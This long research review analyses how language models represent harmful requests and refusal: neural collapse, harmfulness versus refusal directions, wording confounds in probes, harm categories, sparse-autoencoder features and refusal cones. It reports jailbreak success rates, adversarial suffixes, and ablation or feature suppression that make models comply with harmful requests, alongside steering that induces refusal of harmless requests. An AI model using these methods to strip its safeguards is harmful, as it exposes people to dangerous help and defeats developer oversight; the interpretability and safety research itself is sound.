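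The team also tested jailbreaks in the toy language. Some inputs paired an unsafe operator with a safe one, and others mixed safe and unsafe operands. A third kind used operators left out of safety fine-tuning, much as a real attacker might translate a request into a language that refusal training didn't cover. Against the model trained with DPO at the higher learning rate, the weakest of these attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%.

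Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs, and the stronger the attack, the closer they were. The weight change $\Delta W$ barely responded to them. The attacks seem to have worked by not triggering the mechanism that moves unsafe inputs away from safe ones. But the team analysed only successful attacks. In the last layers, an input about to get a normal answer has to differ from one about to get the null token, so some of the similarity to safe inputs comes from selecting attacks that succeeded.

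### Has anyone measured neural collapse directly?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of NC1, or any of the other three properties that Wu and Papyan tested on ordinary text, for harmful requests before and after refusal training. Some studies come close to making this comparison.

*Q-realign* (2026) measures separation with Fisher's discriminant ratio, the squared distance between two class means divided by the sum of the two variances. For two classes of equal size, this ratio is exactly the reciprocal of NC1 along the line joining the means. The paper found that safety-trained chat models separate harmful from harmless prompts well in their intermediate layers, but less well after further fine-tuning on other tasks. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports a similar loss in guard models, which screen text for harm. Both papers start from models that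 have already had safety training, so they don't show how much refusal training added to the separation.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models using a score for how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie. The score was 0.48 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and 8.37 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.69 to 5.67. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored only 1.39, and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a small test. This is good evidence that separation is associated with refusal. But the exact scores are unreliable, because they come from 16 pairs of prompts and three of the seven listed for these and similar models fall outside their own 95% confidence intervals. We also can't tell from a separation score, or from $\tau$, whether either group became more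 tightly clustered.

The most direct evidence on spread comes from an exploratory post, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, by Maruyama and Pace. They followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from near random initialization through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the final chat model. At one middle layer, they measured how far activations lay from their group's mean, for seven categories of harmful prompt and for harmless prompts. The mean squared distance fell by several orders of magnitude, mostly in early and middle pretraining, and then settled. Harmful and harmless prompts followed almost the same curve. The means also moved closer to the origin, so much of the fall was a rescaling of the whole space.

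The harmful curve did not drop away from the harmless one at the end, as it should have if refusal training caused neural collapse at that layer. But collapse is most likely in the final layer, where a middle-layer measurement would miss it. The direction from the harmless mean to the harmful one did turn sharply with supervised fine-tuning, much more than it had between neighbouring checkpoints in late pretraining.

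### Harmful requests or refused requests?

In the toy task, the unsafe inputs are the ones the model learns to refuse, so a cluster of unsafe inputs is also a cluster of refused inputs. Real chat models mistakenly answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to find out whether requests cluster by harmfulness or by refusal.

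They looked at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Models refused far fewer harmful requests without those formatting tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there. At each position, they found the centre of the harmful requests that the model refused and the centre of the harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which centre was nearer to the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused.

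| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Nearer to the harmful centre | Nearer to the accepted centre |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Nearer to the harmless centre | Nearer to the refused centre |

Requests cluster by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model refuses them at the second. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are almost perpendicular. Steering along either one makes a model refuse harmless requests.

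To show that the two directions do different things, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked the model whether each request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction only triggers a refusal.

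The second half of this conclusion is weaker than the first. A reader of the team's summary pointed out that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The team replied that the refusal direction seems mainly to promote tokens with a refusing sense. If so, it could push the model to "No" whatever the model's assessment. In an example from the team's slides, adding the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No" for a request to make a bomb. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because there the steering produced an affirmative word.

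Other work supports the distinction, including *HARC* (2026), which also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. *DataShield* (2026) finds that a model fine-tuned on harmless data complies with more harmful prompts than before, although they remain clearly separable from harmless ones. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared last-layer activations for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in models that reason before they answer. The two groups overlapped a good deal just before the reasoning began and were much further apart just before the final answer.

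The practical value of the harmfulness signal is less certain. Zhao, Huang and colleagues used it to build a detector, Latent Guard, which matched or beat a dedicated safety classifier in their tests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested this kind of detector again and found that it worked no better than watching what the model does when both had the same false-alarm rate.

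Neural collapse is most likely at the last token of the prompt, where the cluster consists of refused requests, including harmless ones that the model refuses by mistake. If researchers measure NC1 with prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, every mistake the model makes will count as scatter, and a perfectly collapsed cluster of refusals could look loose. Zhao, Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether such a cluster is tight, because an activation can be nearer to one centre than the other and still be far from both. They also studied only chat models, so they couldn't compare the clusters before and after refusal training.

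### Are the clusters about harm or about wording?

All of these comparisons need a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, which usually differ in more than harm. Researchers often collect them from different datasets, with different vocabulary and sentence patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes (small classifiers) on the activations of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models to find out how much of the apparent separation comes from these differences in wording.

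The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but they often failed on other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on familiar data but detected only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set. This may be because the harmful prompts in its training data were questions and the harmless ones were commands, while the harmful prompts in AdvBench are commands. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were 84 to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets.

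The team then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly. The probes also classified as malicious 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

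The models can still recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The information is available to the model, but a probe trained on mismatched datasets has an easier cue to use. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found something similar without probes. The main directions of variation for two sets of harmful text did not consistently have more in common with each other than with those for a set of mathematics problems.

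Maruyama and Pace scored prompts by their position along the harmfulness direction and computed the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). At the earliest checkpoints, including one near random initialization, the AUROC was already about 0.9. A network that has learned nothing can't represent harm, so the direction must have been separating the prompts by vocabulary. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the AUROC at those checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. On these rewritten prompts, it then rose unevenly through training and was high again after post-training. On the bomb-to-bread prompts from Wang and colleagues, the untrained network was close to chance and the AUROC rose more steadily. So models develop a representation of harm that goes beyond vocabulary, and a good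 part of it exists before any refusal training.

Results from base models support the same conclusion. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes separating harmful from harmless requests had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on their safety-trained relatives. A classifier using only word counts reached about 0.84. If the probe scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the harmful and harmless means were about 1.9 to 2.2 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction in the base models and about 2.3 to 2.8 in the trained models. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), detection of harmful prompts worked slightly better in two small base models than in their chat versions, and it worked as well in a chat model with its refusals removed as in the original.

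These small differences are consistent with the large increases in distance between base and chat Llamas if pretraining creates the distinction and later training amplifies it. A probe is trained to find whichever direction best separates the groups, however little of the total variance lies along it. A measure such as $\tau$ uses the full distance to each mean, so a distinction along one weak direction has little effect on it. Wording alone can't explain the amplification, since the base and chat models were given the same prompts, but it could contribute if refusal training strengthens a model's reaction to words like "bomb". Maruyama and Pace's steering results also suggest amplification, because harmfulness directions from late pretraining had a modest effect on refusals in the final chat model, while directions taken after supervised fine-tuning had a much larger one.

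Better prompt sets can remove most of the confound. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly trained a word-based classifier to distinguish them from harmless prompts in a similar style. After each round, it kept the half of the prompts that the classifier separated least well. The final pool has 13,527 harmful prompts that such a classifier can't distinguish from the harmless ones. Researchers could test directly for neural collapse by measuring how spread out refused requests from a pool like this are in the final layer, before and after a stage of training that adds only refusals.

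## Do different categories of harm merge into one?

Two studies of harm categories seem to give opposite answers. Shah and colleagues trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and found that a single direction accounted for nearly all of them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal and found that their directions were clearly different.

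### One shared component or eleven directions?

Each of the 55 probes was trained to distinguish ten prompts about one kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate, from ten ordinary instructions. The probes used each layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were about 90% accurate on held-out data. At every layer except the second-to-last, one direction held at least 95% of the energy of the 55 weight vectors. If the vectors were equally long, the typical cosine between them would have to be about 0.95.

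Joad and colleagues also included refusals that have nothing to do with harm. Six of their eleven kinds concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that the model can't sensibly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks, or treat it as a person. The last covers harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each kind, the team computed a direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that call for refusal and on 32 harmless ones, measured just before the reply begins. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine between two kinds' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average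 cosines above 0.95.

Directions can be this distinct and still have a large component in common. Take eleven unit vectors in which every pair has a cosine of 0.5. With $I$ for the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of eleven ones, their matrix of cosines is

$$G = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the stacked vectors. One of them is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{11}{2} = 6$, and the other ten are $\tfrac12$. The total energy is 11, so the strongest component accounts for 6/11, or 55%. The stable rank is only $11/6 \approx 1.83$, even though every pair of vectors is 60 degrees apart. For any $n$ unit vectors with the same pairwise cosine $c$, with $0 < c < 1$, the stable rank is $n/(1+(n-1)c)$, which stays below $1/c$ however many vectors there are.

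The real directions are close to this example. The cosines that Joad and colleagues list for Gemma average 0.55. The strongest component holds about 61% of the energy, so the stable rank is about 1.64.

This only partly reconciles the two studies. At the 95% threshold Shah and colleagues used, the eleven vectors in the example have an effective rank of 10, compared with 1 for the probes. Some of the remaining gap comes from what each team compared. The vectors for five of the kinds Joad and colleagues studied (hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified advice and general safety concerns) have cosines with one another of 0.73 to 0.92, with an average of 0.83, and their strongest component holds about 86% of their energy. The lowest cosines in their study all involve at least one kind unrelated to harm.

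### What the shared harmless mean contributes

Some of this similarity follows from the method. Each direction runs from a harmless mean $\mu_0$ to a category mean $\mu_i$, and most of the directions in both studies start from the same harmless prompts. If two directions have the same length $L$, the distance between the two category means is

$$\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert = L\sqrt{2(1-\cos_{ij})} .$$

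At a cosine of 0.5 this distance equals $L$, so the two category means and the harmless mean form an equilateral triangle. The categories are then as far from each other as they are from harmless requests, so they have not merged. Full neural collapse with twelve separate classes (eleven kinds of refusal plus harmless requests) would also give cosines of exactly 0.5, because the means would form a simplex. If refusal training merged all the categories into one class, the cosines would approach 1.

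The table applies both calculations to eleven directions of equal length.

| Cosine between every pair | Distance between category means, relative to their distance from the harmless mean | Energy in the strongest component | Stable rank | Directions needed for 95% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 9% | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55% | 1.83 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 0.58 | 85% | 1.18 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 95% | 1.05 | 1 |

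The overall average of 0.55 in Gemma is therefore close to what separate, evenly spaced kinds would produce. The average of 0.83 among the five harm-related kinds suggests that they have moved closer together, but they are still more than half as far from each other as they are from harmless requests.

Even this partial merging may be overstated. The harmless prompts came from the WildGuardMix collection, while the prompts for those five kinds came from two other collections. Any difference in how the collections are written would appear in all five directions and make them look alike. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction using harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, which avoids this problem. Its cosines with the same five were lower, from 0.51 to 0.73.

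The probes have a more serious version of the same weakness. All 55 used the same ten harmless prompts, so anything peculiar to those prompts affected every probe. The words that most strongly triggered the probes suggest that this happened. Nine of the top ten words for the weapons probe at layer 16, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", were also among the top ten for the data theft probe at layer 19. Shah and colleagues also sorted the weight vectors into clusters, but these matched the dataset's eleven broad categories of harm no better than chance.

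In a further test, the team removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still about 87% accurate, so the dominant direction leaves out much of the information that distinguishes harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The finding of a single component describes what most easily separates these harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions, and doesn't show that the model treats fraud and weapons as the same thing.

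Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, checked for the effect of a shared starting point. They compared two kinds of request that Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses: harmful ones, and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Measured against the same neutral questions, the directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate the two kinds without using neutral questions, and it made no errors in cross-validation. On the classifier's axis, harmful requests averaged +81, questions about the model −78 and neutral questions +3. The model's activations therefore distinguish these two kinds of refused request, but this is unsurprising with only ten prompts of each kind and such different wording.

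### Does each category carry its own harm signal?

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger design that gives each category its own harmless comparison. It pairs prompts that have the same topic and form but different intent. For example, one harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its partner asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of eleven categories and another 100 covering all of them, keeping only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

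The mixed set gave a general harm direction $v_g$, and each category gave its own direction $v_c$. The researchers then removed the general part from each category's direction:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g .$$

The category residual, $\tilde v_c$, is perpendicular to general harm by construction. If the categories differed only in how strongly they express one harm direction, the residual would be noise. If they differed only in topic, adding the residual to a harmless request should change its apparent topic without making it seem harmful.

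The team added the residuals to harmless requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and asked each model whether the request could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five categories had little or none. The order of the categories by effect was almost the same in each model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Some categories therefore have a harm signal of their own.

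The weak results for the other five categories are harder to interpret. The general direction is close to the average of the eleven category directions, so the residuals sum to nearly zero and can't all point towards greater harm. A category with little effect may have a harm signal close to the average.

The residuals could also cause refusals, but less consistently. In Qwen, adding the hate residual raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of the requests. Adding the illegal activity residual raised that share by 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1% of the requests. This matches the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

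Park and colleagues also found that later layers seem to convert some category-specific signals into the general harm signal. They added a residual at one layer and measured the activation's alignment with general harm at later layers. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did, even though they started out perpendicular to general harm. Because the team set every residual to a common scale before adding it, the experiments show what these directions can do, but not how much they contribute when the model reads a real request.

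### Does one direction control every kind of refusal?

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each of their eleven directions and reported nearly the same behaviour every time. Stronger steering made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction the team used.

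The directions don't all cause refusal to the same degree, but the differences are hard to see when steering is strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything. At 30% of that strength, the four directions for unanswerable requests made Gemma refuse 38 to 40% of harmless prompts, while the others made it refuse 56 to 82%. In Qwen-7B-Chat, steering along the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%.

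Ablation separates the safety-related prompts from the unanswerable ones more clearly. The team removed a direction derived from safety refusals and tested Gemma on prompts it had always refused before. Gemma still refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety-related kind, but 34 to 45% in each of the four unanswerable kinds. The team reports that refusal rates for those four kinds stayed at roughly 30 to 50% across all three models, although one rate in Llama was as low as 11%. The results for Llama and Qwen are less informative because the test prompts were chosen from Gemma's refusals, and the other two models may not have refused all of them even before the ablation.

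More than half of Gemma's refusals of unanswerable requests therefore depended on a direction derived from harmful requests. The mechanism that controls these refusals partly overlaps with the one that controls safety refusals, and the mechanisms for different kinds of safety refusal overlap almost completely.

The example of eleven vectors shows why steering can make directions look more alike than ablation does. Each vector has a cosine of $\sqrt{6/11} \approx 0.74$ with the component they share. Adding any of them moves an activation along the shared component by 74% of the length added, so a strong enough push along any vector has the same effect. Removing one of them is less effective. If an activation lies along the shared component, removing a vector that has cosine $c$ with it leaves a fraction

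$$1-c^2 = 1-\tfrac{6}{11} \approx 0.45$$

of the activation's length in that direction, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing.

This can't fully explain the Gemma results. Removing the direction for any single kind stopped at most 14% of refusals in a test set drawn from all eleven, even for the harm-related directions, which are so similar that removing one should nearly remove the others. Yet a direction computed from 32 selected harmful prompts stopped 96% of safety refusals and 25% of other refusals on the same test set. Directions computed from a mix of all eleven kinds stopped 43 to 79% of refusals on average, depending on how the team chose the prompts. Whether a direction controls refusal evidently depends on something that the cosines don't measure.

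In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy. They used no harmless prompts. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. The difference between the two activations describes how the model shifts between complying with and refusing the same request.

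The researchers represented each category by a plane, using the two main directions in which these differences vary. They measured the overlap between two planes by

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert B_m^\top B_{m'}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $B_m$ are two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane for category $m$. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones. At first the planes overlapped heavily. The team then removed the two directions most closely tied to the final choice between refusing and complying. After that, the overlap averaged 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.0005 for random planes. So the shared decision accounted for much of the apparent similarity between categories, but not all of it.

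They also ablated each category's plane and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{REFUSE}) - \log P(\text{COMPLY}) .$$

In Gemma, ablating one category's plane changed this quantity by an average of 5.03 for that category and 4.73 for the others. A change of 4.73 changes the odds of refusing by a factor of more than 100. In Llama and Mistral, the effect on other categories was also more than 90% as large as the effect on the plane's own category. Ablating random planes had almost no effect.

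These ablations used the original planes, which still contained the decision directions. Removing any plane also removed part of the decision, so it isn't surprising that refusals changed in every category. The experiment supports a shared decision but leaves open whether the parts specific to each category matter for refusal. Gemma showed some evidence of differences between categories. Ablating its plane for deceptive requests had a large effect on refusals of sexual and harmful requests, but ablating the planes for those two categories had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests.

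### What sparse autoencoders add

A difference of means blends everything that distinguishes two groups of prompts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to take such blends apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of candidate directions, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\,d_j .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the directions $d_j$ are called features, and nearly all the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any one activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features. The features are often easier to interpret than the original dimensions. One may respond mainly to requests for malware and another to apologies. Researchers can switch individual features off and see how the model's behaviour changes.

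In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for features that cause refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected the 20 most influential features for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features were common to all the categories in Gemma, and ten were in Llama. Suppressing these common features made the models comply with harmful requests much more often than suppressing the remaining features did, even when the remaining features belonged to the same category as the request. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features had little effect.

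The team proposes that features for particular harms feed into a common set of refusal features, which then produce the refusal. Suppressing features that respond to harmful content weakened the refusal features far more than suppressing random ones did, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the categories could stay separate early in the computation and merge later, in the refusal features. However, the team searched only among features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a single overall refusal direction, so it was likely to find common features and miss any separate route to refusal.

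Joad and colleagues also report a common core of features with a tail of specialized ones. They ranked features by how much more often each was active for refused prompts than for answered ones, and took the top 1,000 for each of the eleven kinds. According to their summary, 878 to 893 features appear in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. This conflicts with their tables, where some pairs of lists have only 731 to 787 features in common, because any feature in all eleven lists must also be shared by every pair.

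The true overlap may also mean less than it seems. This type of autoencoder uses only about 91 of its 16,384 features for a typical activation at the middle layer studied. Fewer than 1,000 features may respond more to refused prompts, in which case features that hardly respond to either group would fill the rest of every list. The specialized features are stronger evidence of separate categories. Some respond to harassment or requests for help with crimes, while others respond to requests to transcribe audio or predict exact future events.

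Khindkar and Povarova used features to test whether different refusals can fail separately. When they switched off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests, Gemma's refusals of those requests fell from 100% to 55%, but it still refused every question about itself. When they switched off the 250 features for questions about itself, its refusals of those questions fell from 100% to 35%, but it still refused 95% of harmful requests. The second result is weaker than it looks because a language model judge found that most of the lost refusals had become evasive answers, and the increase in real compliance was too small to distinguish from zero.

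The same researchers also examined how a model refuses separately from whether it refuses. They added the direction for harmful requests to questions about the model that it already refused. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases about harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The list of phrases included "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

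Joad and colleagues saw the same kind of change when they steered Gemma. Every refusal cited Gemma's limits as a machine when they used the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics when they used the direction for inappropriate topics. Two directions can therefore produce similar refusal rates while carrying different information about the reason for refusing.

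### Are the topics still readable behind a refusal?

If refusal training merged categories of harm completely, a refusing model's activations would no longer show which kind a request involved. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, looked for this information in three Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Their probe uses a fitted linear map to convert an intermediate activation into a final-layer one, then applies the model's own output matrix to get a score for each word. A language model that was not given the version of the model being probed then judged which of the 20 highest-scoring words named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one.

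When the 4-billion-parameter model refused two requests, the probe could still read "credentials" during one refusal and "phishing" during the other. After the researchers trained the model on 200 harmful examples, it answered both requests and used those words.

The main comparison was between a version of each model that had only safety training and a version that first learned from 1,000 harmful examples, then received the same safety training. Both versions almost never complied with harmful requests on a standard test. The probe's top 20 words included slightly more hazardous words for the version trained on harmful examples. The average difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words, and most of the eight types of hazard showed a difference in the same direction. But the size of the difference depends on the probe. In an ablation using one training run per model,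 a simpler readout with no fitted map gave about half the difference or less, and none in the smallest model.

These results show that topic information survives, but not that it survives in the final layer just before the reply, where merging is most likely. Yang and colleagues took their readings at the first word of the reply and at points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. By then, the model could have retrieved the topic from the request even if all harmful requests had merged in that layer.

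The evidence so far suggests that categories of harm merge more in how the model decides to refuse than in how it represents them. The categories keep distinct directions and some of their own harm signals, but their refusals depend largely on a common decision, which other kinds of refusal partly share. One attack could therefore weaken safety refusals across categories, even though the model can still tell the categories apart. Whether refusal training brought the categories closer together is unknown, because these studies examined models that had already had safety training. Answering this would require measuring the distances between category means before and after that training, with matched harmless prompts for each category.

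## How many dimensions control refusal?

The first large study found that a single direction in a model's activations was enough to control refusal across different harmful requests. Later studies found several directions that each affect refusal, and in some models, removing several at once reduced refusals much more than removing one.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. To test whether each model's refusal direction was necessary for refusal, they ablated it while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer, and a safety classifier judged many of the replies unsafe. To test whether the direction was sufficient, the team added it while the model responded to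 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The size of the effect varied with the model and its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, ablated Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters complied 78 to 84% of the time. The three Llama 2 models complied only 4 to 23% of the time with their default system prompt, so they could still refuse most harmful requests after the direction was removed. Without that prompt, they complied 61 to 80% of the time. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording was not the whole explanation for the difference.

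Ablation did little other damage, which matters because an intervention that broke a model would also stop it from refusing. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Some evidence suggests the direction also matters when nobody edits the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply, to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The activations' alignment with the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. The attention components that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction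 to the adversarial suffix. The experiment tested one suffix on one model, and the team describes the whole study as closer to an existence proof than a careful search for the best direction. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name.

### What a successful ablation proves

Removing one vector can stop every refusal in a test even if more than one signal contributes to refusal. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation rises when a request involves weapons and another when it involves deception, and that the model refuses when the two sum to more than 2. One prompt lies at (3, 1) and another at (1, 3), so both score 4. Removing the direction (3, 1) moves the first prompt to (0, 0). The second prompt keeps whatever is perpendicular to that direction:

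$$(1,3)-\frac{1\cdot 3+3\cdot 1}{3^2+1^2}\,(3,1)=(1,3)-0.6\,(3,1)=(-0.8,\;2.4).$$

The second prompt's score is now 1.6, which is 40% of its original score. Both prompts fall below the threshold, so the model answers both, and refusal appears to be one-dimensional. With a threshold of 1.5, the model would still refuse the second prompt, and a researcher would conclude that one direction was not enough, even though the activations are the same. A model that refuses by a wider margin can therefore appear to have higher-dimensional refusal.

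The decision in this example depends on a single sum, so removing the direction (1, 1) would reduce every score to zero. If the model instead adds up only the positive coordinates, removing (1, 1) moves the two prompts to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each then scores 1, and the model answers both. A third prompt at (4, −2) also starts with a score of 4, but it moves to (3, −3) and still scores 3, so the model refuses it. The decision now depends on both coordinates separately, but in a test set without prompts like the third, it would appear to depend on one direction.

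Researchers can also count too many directions. If the refusal score is approximately $w^\top x$, ablating a unit vector $d$ changes it by

$$-(w^\top d)(d^\top x).$$

The first factor is how strongly the decision responds to $d$, and the second is how much of the activation lies along $d$. If the activation has a large component along $d$, removing $d$ can have a large effect even when the decision responds to it only weakly. For example, suppose a model refuses when the first coordinate of its activation exceeds 2, and the activation is (3, 3, 9). Removing the direction (1, 1, 0) moves the activation to (0, 0, 9), and removing (1, −1, 1) moves it to (0, 6, 6). Either ablation stops the refusal, even though the two directions are perpendicular and the decision depends only on the first coordinate.

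In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a related illusion in activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one prompt's run into another's. A direction can have two components, one that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays the same. Patching along this direction changes the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. They demonstrated the illusion inside MLPs and argued that the residual stream, where most refusal researchers intervene, is less prone to it.

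Steering has a similar problem, since a steering vector can include components that later layers ignore. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) computed two vectors for each of five traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. The traits included formality and truthfulness, but not refusal. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their measured effects barely differed. The result would mean little if neither vector affected the output much, which seems possible because even two vectors more than 120 degrees apart produced nearly the same scores.

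### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than a difference of means, to find vectors that make a model answer harmful requests when ablated and refuse harmless ones when added. They penalized changes to the model's ordinary answers. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating these vectors suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference of means, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average. The difference of means is therefore not the only direction that controls refusal.

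The team used the same kind of search to find cones of up to five dimensions. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. The weakest directions had much less effect in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

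But a cone can exist even if refusal depends on a single direction $w$. We can choose $N$ perpendicular unit vectors that all have the same positive cosine with $w$. The squares of these cosines can't add up to more than 1, so each cosine can be as large as $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.45 in five dimensions. Every direction in the cone between these vectors has at least as large a cosine with $w$, so adding enough of any such direction would cause refusal.

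Ablation is a stricter test than steering here, as it was for the eleven kinds of refusal. If the activation lies along $w$, ablating a vector at a corner of the cone leaves half the refusal score when the cone has two dimensions and 80% when it has five. A single mechanism would therefore produce cones whose weakest directions get weaker as dimensions are added, much as the team observed.

Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence for several mechanisms, which comes from asking whether directions act independently. Within one layer, removing a direction $v$ has no effect on the component along a perpendicular direction $r$:

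$$r^\top(x-vv^\top x)=r^\top x .$$

But later layers compute from the altered activation and may write less of $r$ into the residual stream. The team found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and ablating either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. The two directions could be part of the same chain of computation.

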